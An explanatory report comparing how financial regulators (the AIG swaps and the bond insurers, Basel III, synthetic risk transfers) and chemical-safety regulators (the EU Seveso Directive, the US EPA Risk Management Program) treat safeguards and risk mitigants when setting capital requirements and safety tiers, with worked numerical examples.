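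No regulator monitored the whole of AIG. The Office of Thrift Supervision oversaw the parent company but had no authority over the swaps. In August 2008, about a month before the rescue, Kevin Coffey, an analyst at the New York Fed, warned that AIG was under increasing pressure and appeared to need substantial longer-term funds, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

### The rescue

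On September 15, 2008, Standard & Poor's cut AIG's rating to A–. The next day, the New York Fed gave AIG an $85 billion credit line. Total government assistance reached $182 billion. In 2010 the Congressional Budget Office expected taxpayers to lose $36 billion, but the Treasury reported a gain of $22.7 billion when it sold its last AIG shares in December 2012.

The Congressional Oversight Panel criticized the government for not using its leverage to make AIG's counterparties accept less than full payment. The New York Fed asked the largest swap counterparties for concessions in November 2008, but nearly all refused. Timothy Geithner, who had led the New York Fed, testified that full payment was necessary to stop a panic. Either way, the payments are no evidence that banks were right to count AIG's protection as sound, because AIG could not have paid with its own money.

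### The bond insurers

Bond insurers promise to pay the interest and principal on a bond if the issuer does not. They traditionally insured bonds issued by American states and cities, which rarely default, so they could guarantee very large amounts with little capital. By the mid-2000s several were also insuring mortgage securities, which had high ratings but a much shorter history.

ACA, one of the smaller bond insurers, had about $400 million of capital and had sold protection on more than $60 billion of debt. In December 2007, Standard & Poor's cut its rating from A to CCC, a grade for firms close to default. Merrill Lynch wrote down its protection from bond insurers by $3.1 billion for that quarter. The Canadian bank CIBC took a charge of about $2 billion, mainly on protection from ACA. Ambac and MBIA, the two largest bond insurers, lost their top ratings from Standard & Poor's and Moody's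 in June 2008, and Ambac's parent company went bankrupt in 2010.

The write-downs were large because the protection had become valuable. Suppose a bank holds a $1 billion mortgage security with full protection, and the security's market value falls to $400 million. The protection is now worth $600 million if the insurer is sound. If investors expect the insurer to pay only half of what it owes, the bank must write off $300 million, even though the insurer has not missed a payment. If the security had kept its value, the insurer's weakness would have cost the bank almost nothing.

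### What the rules had missed

The old capital rules gave too much weight to a protection seller's rating or legal form. AIG's rating mostly reflected its large and fairly sound insurance businesses. The rating also helped AIG negotiate lenient collateral terms, which made AIG more fragile because a downgrade could then trigger large collateral demands all at once.

The rules also assessed loans one at a time, so a bank could cover hundreds of loans with protection from one seller, and many banks could use the same seller, without raising the capital requirement for any loan. The rules focused on the risk that a seller would default, but the Basel Committee estimated in 2011 that defaults caused only about a third of the crisis losses from counterparty credit risk. The other two-thirds came from write-downs like those on the bond insurers' promises.

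Basel III, the package of reforms that followed, added a capital charge for such write-downs. A bank marks down its trades with a counterparty to reflect the chance that the counterparty won't pay, and the amount of the markdown is called the credit valuation adjustment. The new charge makes the bank hold capital against increases in this adjustment, in addition to the capital it must hold against the counterparty's default.

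Banks must now look for wrong-way risk and stress-test its effects. If a bank buys a swap on a company from a seller with legal ties to that company, and identifies specific wrong-way risk, it must calculate its exposure as if the company were in liquidation. This rule is strict but narrow, since it would cover a firm that sold protection on its own subsidiary but not AIG, which had no legal ties to the mortgage borrowers.

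In countries that let banks use ratings, protection on a securitization now has to come from a seller that was rated at least A– when it sold the protection and is still rated at least BBB–. Governments, banks and some other regulated firms qualify separately. The rating rule would have excluded ACA after its downgrade. But AIG would have passed, because it was rated AA or better when it sold most of its swaps and was still rated A– on the day of its rescue. The rule excludes weak sellers only if rating agencies notice the weakness in time.

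Two other changes probably do more to reduce the risk from a seller like AIG. Since 2019, Basel standards have generally limited a bank's exposure to any one group of connected counterparties to 25% of its core capital, and a protected loan counts as an exposure to the protection seller. This limits how much each bank can rely on one seller, but many banks can still rely on the same one.

The other change is central clearing. In 2009, G20 leaders agreed to move standardized derivatives to central counterparties, which are clearing houses that become the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer. A central counterparty collects collateral from both sides, and its members contribute to a shared fund for losses. AIG's swaps were mostly too customized for this, but later rules also require large financial firms to exchange collateral on many uncleared swaps, whatever the firms' credit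 ratings. A seller in AIG's position would therefore have to find cash from the start, which should discourage it from selling so much protection. The drawback is that the financial system now depends heavily on the clearing houses.

### Synthetic risk transfers

The closest modern equivalent of AIG's capital-relief swaps is the synthetic risk transfer (SRT), in which a bank keeps its loans and pays investors to bear part of the losses. The Basel Committee's *Synthetic risk transfers* (2026) gives the example of a €2 billion loan pool with an average risk weight of 55%. At the minimum capital ratio of 8%, the pool requires €88 million of capital. The bank bears losses up to 1% of the pool, buys protection on the next 8%, and bears any losses beyond that.

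| Part of the pool | Amount (€m) | Who bears the losses | Risk weight | Minimum capital (€m) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First 1% of losses | 20 | Bank | 1,250% | 20.0 |
| Next 8% | 160 | Investors | 0% | 0 |
| Remaining 91% | 1,820 | Bank | 15% | 21.8 |
| Total | 2,000 | | | 41.8 |

Protection on €160 million of losses thus saves about €46 million of capital. Most of the saving comes from the remaining 91%, whose risk weight falls from 55% to 15% because others now bear the earlier losses.

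SRTs protected about €750 billion, or 1.1%, of bank assets in the euro area, Britain, the United States and Canada. At the end of 2024, they covered an average of 12% of corporate loans at listed banks in the EU, Britain and Switzerland, and more than a third at a few of those banks. *Global SRT Market Overview 2025*, from IACPM, an association of credit portfolio managers, put new transactions in 2025 at €30 billion, up 20%.

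### The case that the reforms suffice

The strongest argument for current practice is that most investors pay in advance. In the example, they would hand over €160 million in cash or high-quality collateral at the start, and the bank would use it to cover losses as they occurred. The bank would therefore stay protected even if the investors went bankrupt. AIG, by contrast, had promised to pay later. The Basel Committee reports that investors pay in advance in between 85% and 90% of American transactions and in all British transactions to date. The exceptions are mainly protection from public bodies, such as development banks, and from some insurers.

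SRTs are also generally simpler than the products that banks used before 2008. The Committee found no investors currently repackaging SRTs into further securities, a practice that had made it hard to see who bore the losses. In the EU and Britain, banks or other eligible parties must normally keep at least 5% of the risk, which gives them a reason to lend carefully. The European Central Bank asks for three months' notice of a transaction and can refuse capital relief if the bank has not transferred enough risk. Supervisors in the United States and Canada generally do not require advance approval for standard structures.

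Few banks depend heavily on the capital relief from SRTs. *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers* (2026), an article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, found that SRTs raised the core capital ratios of 44 banks that use them by an average of 0.43 percentage points, in banking sectors where the average ratio is between 14% and 16%. The market also held up during recent turbulence, including the Covid-19 pandemic, when specialized funds may have helped by continuing to buy. But it held up partly because the underlying loans performed well.

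### The case that they do not

Both official studies accept that SRTs have not been through a long period of heavy loan losses. Advance payment protects a bank from a seller that cannot pay, but not from one that declines to renew. A typical EU transaction lasts two to four years, but the bank often wants to lend to the same customers for longer. If investors lose money in a recession and decline new transactions, the bank has to raise capital, sell loans or lend less. Other banks may face the same problem at the same time. This is also a form of wrong-way risk, because new protection becomes scarce just as borrowers weaken.

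There are also few sellers. In Britain, the ten largest provided nearly 60% of the protection in recent years, according to *The rise and risks of synthetic risk transfers*. GARP (2026), an association of risk professionals, suggests that newer investors may be quicker to leave than specialists such as the Dutch pension manager PGGM.

Risk can also return to the banking system when banks lend to the investors who took it on. In an example from the Basel Committee, a fund buys a $100 SRT note with $40 of its own money and $60 borrowed from a bank, usually not the one that issued the note. The note pays 5 percentage points above the risk-free rate and the loan costs 3 points above it, so borrowing raises the fund's return on its own money from 5 points above the risk-free rate to 8. But if losses on the loans the note covers cut its value to $50 and the fund fails, the lending bank loses $10.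 The banking system has then transferred less risk than the capital rules assume.

The loan in this example lasts six months and the note lasts three years. If the bank refuses to renew the loan, the fund may have to hand the note over to the bank, which in effect becomes a protection seller. The bank would probably receive the note in a bad market, and SRT notes are hard to sell even when markets are good.

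Nobody has reliable figures for this lending. Before April 2025, Britain's PRA linked it to about 10% of the global SRT market and found that some banks had counted the collateral imprudently for capital purposes. The article in the BIS review is more reassuring. It gives a rough estimate of €10 billion for investors' total borrowing and describes daily margin calls and haircuts of 40% to 60%, though the Basel Committee reports haircuts as low as 26%. The lending currently looks too small to threaten the banking system, but supervisors would struggle to tell if that changed.

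Sweden's regulator requires extra capital from banks that rely heavily on SRTs, to cover the risk that the banks cannot renew them. Most supervisors set no overall limit on the capital relief a bank can get from SRTs. In December 2025, Bloomberg Law's *Banking Watchdog Mulls Tighter SRT Disclosure Guidelines* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Basel Committee was working on stricter SRT disclosure guidelines for banks.

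## Why do safeguards not lower a chemical site's tier under the Seveso Directive?

A chemical site's tier depends on which dangerous substances the operator holds and how much of each, regardless of the equipment that protects them. With this rule, EU lawmakers avoided having to judge whether safeguards will work in a crisis. Bank supervisors have to make that judgment about mitigants because a bank's capital requirement depends on it. A chemical site's safeguards matter later, when the operator has to show the authorities that it has done enough to prevent accidents.

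The Seveso Directive is named after an Italian town where a chemical plant released dioxin in 1976. The current version, which has applied since June 2015, bases a site's tier on hazard. It defines a *hazard* as an intrinsic property of a substance or situation that could cause damage, and *risk* as the likelihood of a specific effect. A scrubber, which washes toxic gas out of air before the air escapes, lowers the risk from a tank of chlorine, but the chlorine is as poisonous as before, so the site's tier stays the same. The EU's AI Act similarly starts from what a model is capable of.

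### Thresholds

Annex I to the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012) sets two quantity thresholds for most substances. A site that holds at least the lower amount is lower-tier, and one that holds at least the higher amount is upper-tier. Some thresholds apply to a whole category, such as flammable gases, but those for the 48 named substances or groups generally take priority.

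| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Category 1 acute toxics (the most poisonous category) | 5 | 20 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Liquefied flammable gases and natural gas | 50 | 200 |
| Fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Petrol, diesel and similar fuels | 2,500 | 25,000 |

A few substances have a single threshold. A site with 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in 1984, goes straight into the upper tier.

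The operator must count the largest amount that is present or likely to be present at any one time. An empty tank that it expects to fill with 30 tonnes of chlorine counts as 30 tonnes. The operator must also count substances that could foreseeably form if a process went out of control. The dioxin at Seveso formed in this way, and the threshold for dioxins is now one kilogram.

The directive also has no exemption for sites that exceed a threshold only briefly, according to the Seveso Expert Group's *Directive 2012/18/EU (Seveso-III-Directive) Questions & Answers* (2018), a non-binding guide agreed between the European Commission and national experts. However, the operator can ignore a stock of up to 2% of the threshold (200 kilograms of chlorine, for the lower tier) if it is kept where it could not set off a major accident elsewhere on the site.

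### Adding up different substances

An operator could otherwise stay out of the directive by holding many substances, each just below its own threshold. The summation rule prevents this. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results:

q1/Q1 + q2/Q2 + q3/Q3 + …

Here q is the quantity held and Q is the threshold. A site is upper-tier if the sum is at least 1 with the upper-tier thresholds, and lower-tier if it is at least 1 only with the lower-tier thresholds.

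Suppose a site holds 8 tonnes of chlorine and 3 tonnes of another substance in category 1 for acute toxicity. Neither amount reaches a threshold on its own, but the lower-tier sum is 8/10 + 3/5 = 1.4 and the upper-tier sum is 8/25 + 3/20 = 0.47, so the site is lower-tier.

| Site | Lower-tier sum | Upper-tier sum | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 t of chlorine, 3 t of the other toxic | 1.40 | 0.47 | Lower tier |
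| The same, with a scrubber that would catch 99% of a release | 1.40 | 0.47 | Lower tier |
| Chlorine cut to 3 t | 0.90 | 0.27 | Not covered |
| Chlorine raised to 22 t | 2.80 | 1.03 | Upper tier |

The scrubber makes no difference, while removing 5 tonnes of chlorine takes the site out of the directive altogether.

The operator does this calculation separately for health, physical and environmental hazards, and any one sum of 1 or more is enough to put the site in the tier. Chlorine is also very toxic to aquatic life, so the 8 tonnes count toward both the health sum and the environmental sum.

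The threshold can also depend on how the operator uses a substance. The Seveso Expert Group gives the example of a site that holds o-xylene, a flammable liquid, in three conditions: 5,000 tonnes at ordinary temperature, 10 tonnes under raised pressure and temperature, and 5 tonnes above its boiling point. The respective upper-tier thresholds are 50,000, 200 and 50 tonnes, which gives a sum of 0.25, so the site is lower-tier. If the operator had to apply the strictest threshold to the whole stock, the site would be far into the upper tier. An operator can reduce its sum by running a process at a lower temperature, because that removes part of the hazard itself.

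### Safeguards that count for everyone

Lawmakers took some safeguards into account when they set the thresholds, but only for whole classes of product. A site enters the lower tier when it holds 2,500 tonnes of petrol, whereas the threshold for the most flammable category of liquids is 10 tonnes. According to the Seveso Expert Group, the petrol threshold is high because the technology and safety systems for petrol are highly standardized, and because lawmakers wanted to leave out small filling stations.

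Packaging affects the thresholds for some explosives. The lowest-hazard types, which include many consumer fireworks, have thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes. If the operator unpacks or repacks them, the thresholds fall to 10 and 50 tonnes unless the operator can show that the hazard is still low.

In both cases, regulators assess a standard safeguard once and apply the result to every site. Like the Basel Committee's fixed haircuts, the thresholds have no individual exceptions, so the owner of an unusually safe petrol depot cannot ask for a higher one.

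### Where a site's own safeguards count

At both tiers, the operator must take all necessary measures to prevent major accidents and limit their consequences, and must be able to prove to the authority at any time that it has done so. An inspector who doubts that the scrubber works therefore does not have to show that it would fail.

Both tiers must also notify the authority of what they hold and write a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier operator has to prepare an internal emergency plan and a safety report as well. The European Parliament and Council require it to demonstrate in the report that:

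- its prevention policy and safety management system are in operation;
- it has identified the hazards and possible accident scenarios, and has taken the measures needed to prevent such accidents and limit the harm;
- the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the relevant equipment are adequately safe and reliable;
- it has drawn up its internal emergency plan.

The report must also give the authorities enough information to write an emergency plan for the surrounding area and to decide what others may build nearby.

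The scrubber does count here. The operator can argue that it would contain a particular release, but must then show that it is reliable enough to do so. The directive has no equivalent of banking's haircuts. For each scenario, it requires either a probability or the conditions in which the accident could happen. The Seveso Expert Group explains that the directive leaves this choice to national law or, if national law does not settle it, to the operator. This suits countries with different traditions of risk analysis, but one authority may accept a scrubber that another would reject.

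The authority examines the report and must send the operator its conclusions before construction or operation begins. The operator reviews the report at least every five years, after a major accident, and when new facts or technical knowledge justify it. The report must also mention the small stocks that the operator could ignore when working out the site's tier, and explain why they are harmless.

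Safety measures do not lower a site's tier, but the authority must prohibit the use of the site, or the part concerned, if they are seriously deficient. A site could therefore be closed for lacking a scrubber. The authority may also prohibit use if the operator fails to send its notification or report on time, although the Seveso Expert Group reserves this for blatant disregard of the rules.

Authorities inspect sites whether or not they have received a safety report. Inspectors examine the site's technical, organizational and managerial systems and check whether any report matches what they find. If they discover an important breach, they must return within six months. For lower-tier sites, which do not have to produce a safety report, inspections are probably the main outside check on whether the safeguards work.

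### The narrow reliefs

One form of relief excludes a substance from the directive for all operators. The European Commission first assesses whether the substance could cause a major accident in practice, under normal conditions or foreseeable abnormal ones. It considers the substance's physical form, its inherent properties, such as how readily it disperses, and, for mixtures, the maximum concentration. It may also consider containment and generic packing. If the Commission concludes that a major accident is impossible, it can propose legislation to exclude the substance. Operators get no relief from this procedure until the law changes.

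Another relief is that public authorities can decide, with reasons, that an upper-tier site's safety report shows no need for the external emergency plan they would normally write. They usually do so because an accident would not reach beyond the site boundary or would not threaten health or the environment, according to the European Commission's *On the implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025). A well-designed scrubber could presumably help show this. This is the nearest the directive comes to giving regulatory credit for a site's own equipment, but the site stays in the upper tier, and much of the work saved is the authority's.

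Inspection intervals can also vary. By default, inspectors visit upper-tier sites at least once a year and lower-tier sites at least once every three years. An authority can set different intervals if it systematically appraises the hazards of its sites, considering at least their potential impact and compliance records. A site with a good record may therefore be inspected less often, somewhat like a site in OSHA's voluntary program.

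The 1996 directive went a little further. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), an upper-tier operator could write a shorter safety report if it satisfied the authority that particular substances were "in a state incapable of creating a major-accident hazard." The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 26 June 1998* (1998) set out four grounds, of which the operator had to meet at least one:

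- The substance was a solid that could not foreseeably release enough matter or energy to create a major-accident hazard.
- Its packaging or containment, together with the quantity, kept the largest possible release harmless "under any circumstances."
- The stock was too small, and too far from other dangerous substances, to cause a major accident or start one.
- The substance belonged to a dangerous category but could not itself create a major-accident hazard.

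The second ground gave credit for containment, but few safeguards could meet its terms. A scrubber would almost certainly not have qualified, because its pump or power supply can break down. The European Commission also made clear that these criteria did not affect the threshold calculation, so an operator that qualified stayed in the upper tier but could include less information in its safety report.

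The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010) would have extended this idea by letting national authorities exempt individual sites, on criteria based on those of 1998. In its *Summary of the Impact Assessment* (2010), the Commission said the exemptions could have covered some or all of the directive's requirements, and it expected savings for industry with little or no loss of protection. It also identified a risk of market distortion, because competing firms with similar sites would face different costs if one country granted exemptions freely and another did not. The final directive contains neither the site exemptions nor the shorter report.

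### Is quantity a good basis for tiers?

The main advantage of leaving safeguards out of the tier calculation is simplicity. An operator can work out its tier from a stock list, an inspector can check it by looking in the tanks, and nobody has to estimate how often a scrubber fails before deciding which duties apply. This simplicity matters with more than 11,000 sites. EPA refused to count shutoff valves partly for the same reason.

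Classifying sites without crediting their safeguards also preserves the duties that show whether those safeguards work. In the United States, a dike can help exempt a process from maintenance and audit requirements. Under Seveso, a scrubber does not exempt an operator from the safety report, in which the operator must justify the scrubber.

The thresholds also give operators a reason to reduce the hazard itself. A firm that replaces chlorine with something less toxic, or orders smaller deliveries, may drop a tier. A smaller stock can't break down as a pump can, though the operator could let it grow again.

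An operator may still try to describe its stock favorably. The Seveso Expert Group discusses a warehouse that holds 20 tonnes of category 1 toxics, 16 of which the operator claims are exempt because they are in transit. The warehouse is upper-tier if all 20 tonnes count, but the directive would not apply if only 4 did. The group rejects the claim because the warehouse exists to store such goods. Classification leaves more room for error, since operators have to classify waste mixtures themselves. These disputes are about what is in the building, which is easier to settle than how a safeguard would perform in an accident that has never happened.

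One objection is that quantity is a crude measure of danger, since 12 tonnes of chlorine put a site in the same tier whether it is beside a school or on an empty plain. The authorities consider location separately from the tier, for example in planning decisions and in a duty to identify neighboring sites where one accident could worsen another. A site's status can also change because the rules for classifying chemicals change, even if nothing on the site does. In 2010, when lawmakers had to link the directive to the EU's new classification system, the European Commission estimated that up to 405 sites could drop out and up to 342 could come in, depending on how lawmakers made the link.

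Thresholds also give firms a reason to stay just below them. A site with 27 tonnes of chlorine is in the upper tier. If the firm instead keeps 9 tonnes at each of three distant sites, with no other dangerous substances, the directive covers none of them. The worst accident at any one site becomes smaller, but an accident can now happen in three places, and none of them needs a prevention policy under the directive. Smaller stocks may also mean more deliveries, and the directive does not apply to road and rail transport outside the sites. It is hard to know how common this splitting is, because sites below the thresholds do not have to notify anyone under the directive.

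An operator that invests in excellent safeguards does not get a lower tier, so the directive relies on legal duties and inspections, whereas EPA also uses an incentive. This may cost a well-protected site fairly little. The European Commission put the directive's administrative costs for industry at about €52 million a year in 2010, when it covered around 10,000 sites. That is roughly €5,000 per site, although upper-tier sites presumably pay much more. The estimate excludes physical safety measures, which operators need whatever their tier.

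### The record from 2019 to 2022

The directive covered 11,059 sites in 2022, about 2% more than in the same 27 countries in 2018. About 43% were upper-tier. The European Commission reports that nine countries prohibited the use of 67 sites over the four years because of serious deficiencies. Authorities therefore use this power, but rarely, since those sites make up 0.6% of the total.

Authorities inspected 65% of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69% in the previous period. The other upper-tier sites had inspection programs based on hazard appraisals. About 86% of lower-tier sites were inspected at least every three years, up from 65%. Some 96% of upper-tier sites had an external emergency plan or an official decision that they didn't need one. The directive requires authorities to test these plans every three years, but in 2022 they had not done so for 21% of existing plans.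 They mostly blamed the Covid-19 pandemic, and some cited a lack of staff or money. Untested emergency plans are doubtful mitigants, and it was public bodies rather than operators that had failed to test them.

The EU's accident database lists 87 events for the period: 62 major accidents, 24 near misses and one other event. The Commission concludes that there were 22 major accidents a year on average, but that figure matches the total of 87 events. The 62 major accidents average about 16 a year. The number of deaths is also uncertain, because the Commission's report gives 40 in its text and 24 in a chart.

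Both accident counts are probably too low. Countries often publish an accident only after an investigation, and the Commission says the delay is usually six months to two years. The published number of major accidents falls from 24 in 2021 to six in 2022, probably more because investigations were unfinished than because sites became safer.

The Commission sees these data as evidence that the directive contributes significantly to a low frequency of major accidents. It drew a similar conclusion from an earlier decline. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2010) shows that reported accidents fell from more than 10 per 1,000 sites in 2000–2002 to about eight in 2006–2008. This is weak evidence about the directive's effect because there is no comparison with similar sites that the directive doesn't cover. Technology also improved over the same years, and the EU's enlargement changed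 the mix of sites.

Most of the accidents published for 2019–2022 happened at upper-tier sites, although these are a minority of sites. This fits the view that larger stocks are more dangerous, but the reporting rules may explain part of it. One criterion for reporting an accident is that it involves at least 5% of the upper-tier threshold (1.25 tonnes for chlorine), and an accident at a site with a small stock is less likely to reach that amount.

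Countries also have to report accidents only if they happen at sites the directive covers. A leak from a site with 9.9 tonnes of chlorine and nothing else would not have to be reported, however many people it harmed. The data therefore cannot show whether the thresholds are in the right place, or whether accidents would be more or less common if safeguards could lower a site's tier.

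## Which safeguards count in a US chemical plant's worst-case analysis?

Operators in the United States have to calculate how far the worst release from a chemical process could travel and still harm people. EPA lets them count some safeguards that shorten this distance and tells them to ignore the rest. A dike can move a process into a tier with lighter requirements, but a scrubber cannot, even if it would catch nearly all of the gas. Under the Seveso Directive, neither changes a site's tier.

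### Three programs and their entry tests

The Risk Management Program's rules are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical Accident Prevention Provisions*, usually called Part 68. The program's threshold for chlorine is 2,500 pounds in a process. Connected vessels count as one process, and so do separate vessels if a single release could involve them. EPA assigns each process, rather than each site, to one of three program levels, so one site can have processes in all three.

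| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry test | The worst case reaches no public receptor, no recent accident caused certain offsite harm, and the operator has coordinated with local responders | Any process that fits neither of the others | Not eligible for Program 1, and either in a listed industry (such as oil refining) or subject to OSHA's process safety standard |
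| Scenarios | Worst case | Worst case and alternatives | Worst case and alternatives |
| Prevention duties | Certify that no more measures are needed | Hazard review, procedures, training, maintenance, investigations, audits | The same subjects in more depth, plus controls on changes, startups, contractors and hot work |

A public receptor is a place outside the site where a release could harm members of the public, such as a home, a school, an office or a park. A wildlife refuge does not count, and the operator only has to list any refuge within range. However, a release in the past five years that led to a cleanup at a refuge would disqualify the process.

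The operator must analyze a worst case for every Program 1 process, according to EPA's *Program levels and the difference in worst-case release analysis requirements*. For Programs 2 and 3, one worst case can usually represent all the toxic substances on the site, and another can represent all the flammable ones.

Operators in Program 1 are still subject to the Clean Air Act's general duty clause, which EPA can enforce without writing further rules. The clause requires operators in all three programs to identify hazards, maintain a safe facility and minimize the consequences of any release.

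### How the operator builds the worst case

For a toxic substance, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take the largest amount that any single vessel or pipe holds.
2. Assume that all of it escapes. A gas escapes over 10 minutes. A liquid spills at once and evaporates from the pool.
3. Assume a light wind of 1.5 meters per second and very stable air, in which a cloud disperses slowly.
4. Find the distance at which the concentration falls to the *toxic endpoint*. For many substances, this is the level that nearly everyone could breathe for up to an hour without serious lasting harm or symptoms that would stop them from protecting themselves.

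For a flammable substance, the operator instead assumes that a vapor cloud explodes and finds how far a pressure wave of 1 pound per square inch would travel. The operator must base the analysis on a smaller vessel if that vessel would cause harm farther beyond the fence because it is hotter, at higher pressure or nearer the fence.

EPA's worst-case scenario assumes the failure of one vessel or pipe, so a fire that burst several tanks could exceed it. In 1993 EPA proposed a scenario in which a process instantly lost its entire contents. It settled on a single vessel or pipe after hundreds of commenters objected that instant total loss was not technically feasible for complex systems.

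### Safeguards that shorten the distance

Passive mitigation is one of two kinds of safeguard that count in the worst-case analysis. EPA's *What measures qualify as "passive mitigation"?* gives building enclosures, dikes and containment walls as examples. It excludes sprinklers, water curtains, valves, scrubbers and flares, because they need people, machinery or power to work.

To count, a safeguard must be passive and must also be able to withstand the event that causes the release and still function as intended. When EPA proposed this test in 1995, it had earthquakes, storms and explosions in mind. A wall that the exploding tank would knock down gets no credit, and presumably neither does a dike that stays standing but lets the first surge of liquid wash over it.

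The operator applies this test itself. It must keep a record of each safeguard it relied on and the safeguard's expected effect on the release, but Part 68 does not require EPA to approve the credit first.

The other kind of safeguard is an administrative control, which in this analysis means a written limit on how much a vessel may hold. If a plant's procedures keep a 100-ton tank at most half full, the operator can start the calculation from 50 tons. The limit must allow for anything staff might add in an emergency or a shutdown, according to EPA's *Administrative controls considered when determining worst-case release quantity*. An operator that exceeds its limit violates the rule unless it has revised the limit, redone the analysis and sent EPA a new plan.

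A written procedure that limits how much a tank holds counts while an automatic valve does not, which is odd because people forget procedures. A few commenters made this point in the 1990s. EPA replied that such limits had been reliable at many sites and that credit would encourage more operators to adopt them. Another likely reason is that a half-empty tank has less to release, whatever fails afterwards. EPA refused to count mechanical devices that limit the quantity, reasoning that the written limit provides a backup if the device fails.

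### A chlorine container, outdoors and indoors

Suppose a water treatment plant stores several 2,000-pound containers of chlorine, which together exceed the threshold. The worst case is the loss of one container. Outdoors, the release rate is 2,000 pounds over 10 minutes, or 200 pounds per minute.

EPA's *Risk Management Program Guidance for Offsite Consequence Analysis* (1999) has a simplified method for gas released inside an enclosed building. It multiplies the outdoor release rate by 0.55, which lowers the rate here to 110 pounds per minute. The building slows the release but does not contain it, because the chlorine from a full container would expand to roughly 300 cubic meters of gas and an ordinary building is not airtight.

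The distance to the toxic endpoint falls proportionally less than the release rate. An operator would find the distance in EPA's tables or with a dispersion model. Suppose the distance is 3 miles for an outdoor release and grows with the square root of the release rate. The building cuts the release rate to 55% of the outdoor rate, so the distance falls to 3 × √0.55, or about 2.2 miles.

| Arrangement | Release rate in the worst case (pounds per minute) | Illustrative distance (miles) |
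| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000-pound containers, outdoors | 200 | 3.0 |
| 2,000-pound containers, in a building | 110 | 2.2 |
| The same building with a scrubber | 110 | 2.2 |
| 150-pound cylinders, outdoors | 15 | 0.8 |
| 150-pound cylinders, in a building | 8 | 0.6 |

The building moves the process into Program 1 if the nearest home is 2.5 miles away and the process passes the other tests, but it makes no difference to the tier if the nearest home is a mile away. Water treatment plants are often close to the people they serve, so this credit probably helps few of them.

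Smaller cylinders shorten the distance far more than the building does, even if the plant stores the same total amount, because the analysis assumes that only one cylinder fails. This rewards plants for making the most likely accidents smaller. But the analysis ignores the possibility that an earthquake could break many cylinders at once.

The loss of a credited safeguard can also go unnoticed under the rule. An operator must redo its analysis within six months of a change that could alter the distance by a factor of two or more. In this example, demolishing the building would lengthen the distance by only about a third. The process would no longer qualify for Program 1, and the operator would have to move it to Program 2 or 3 but might not realize this until the next five-year review.

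### Where a scrubber does count

Operators of Program 2 and 3 processes must also analyze *alternative scenarios*, accidents more likely than the worst case. They need at least one for each toxic substance and one for all flammable substances together. Common examples are a split hose, a leaking pipe joint or an overfilled tank. Operators can assume the site's typical weather instead of the worst-case conditions.

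In an alternative release scenario, active safeguards count as well as passive ones if they could withstand the event that caused the release and would still work. EPA's *Active mitigation systems (e.g., scrubbers) and alternative release scenarios* applies this rule to a wastewater plant whose operator says its chlorine scrubber should stop any release from reaching the toxic endpoint offsite. EPA says the operator must ignore the scrubber in the worst-case analysis but may count it in the alternative scenario if it meets the same conditions.

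Whether a scrubber gets credit depends on the cause of the accident. If a hose splits while the plant has power, the scrubber's fan and pump should run normally. If an earthquake breaks the hose and cuts the power, the scrubber gets no credit unless it has a backup power supply that would survive the earthquake.

The operator must normally choose an alternative scenario that reaches the endpoint offsite. If the scrubber prevents every such scenario, the operator must still analyze and report an alternative scenario in which the harmful concentration stays inside the fence. The plant's neighbors could then read about a worst-case release that travels for miles and an alternative release that stays onsite.

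The alternative scenario does not affect which program applies, so a scrubber cannot reduce the operator's duties, though it can improve the results the operator shares with local emergency planners.

### Why EPA excluded active systems

In 1993, EPA proposed that operators assume every safeguard would fail in the worst case and that only passive ones would work in alternative scenarios. In 1995, it proposed to let operators count passive safeguards in the worst case and also count active ones in alternative scenarios, and it kept both changes in the final 1996 rule.

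EPA's main evidence against active systems was that some accidents disable them. It cited explosions that had destroyed the pipes supplying water to fight fires. However, it thought it unrealistic to assume that a passive system designed for a catastrophe would fail. EPA also doubted that it could review active systems closely enough to use them in assigning tiers (see the first section).

Some companies wanted credit for active systems that were unlikely to fail, such as those with backups. They argued that a worst case without working safeguards was not credible and would mislead the public and emergency planners. They also wanted the rules to encourage firms to install more protection. A plant that spends heavily on a scrubber has to publish the same worst-case distance as an identical plant without one.

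EPA answered that the worst case was mainly meant to start a conversation between a plant and its neighbors, not to be the main basis for emergency planning. An operator could also publish an extra version of the scenario showing what its active systems would achieve. This reasonably answers the complaint about misleading the public. It is less convincing on incentives, because the worst case also determines who qualifies for Program 1, and the extra version does not affect that.

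It is unclear how much investment the rule discourages, because a scrubber still protects the firm from lawsuits and lost production, and it counts in the alternative scenarios. However, one type of example is weak evidence for excluding every active system, including those with independent backups. Earthjustice's *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention* reports more than 2,800 incidents and 113 deaths at covered sites since 2004, but these figures do not show how often active systems worked.

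Regulators could instead give an active system partial credit based on how often it fails. Engineers already do this when they design plants, but someone has to check the failure rates.

### Bhopal

The best-known failure of active safeguards happened at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of December 2, 1984. Water entered a tank that held about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate and started a runaway reaction. (Union Carbide blamed sabotage, while others blamed poor maintenance and design.) The pressure forced toxic gas out through a vent and over the city, where it killed thousands of people.

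The plant had several systems that should have helped. The scrubber, meant to neutralize escaping gas, was on standby and was too small for anything like this flow. The flare, meant to burn the gas, was out of service because workers had removed a length of corroded pipe. Managers had shut down the tank's refrigeration months earlier. The plant's water sprays could not reach the height at which the gas came out.

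All of these were active systems, so none would have earned credit in an American worst-case analysis. Most were already off, disconnected or inadequate when the accident began, rather than disabled by it. A test of only whether the equipment could survive the accident would have missed this. EPA's wording also requires the equipment to work, but the operator judges this when it writes the analysis, possibly years before the accident, so the flare might have passed if its pipe was still in place at the time.

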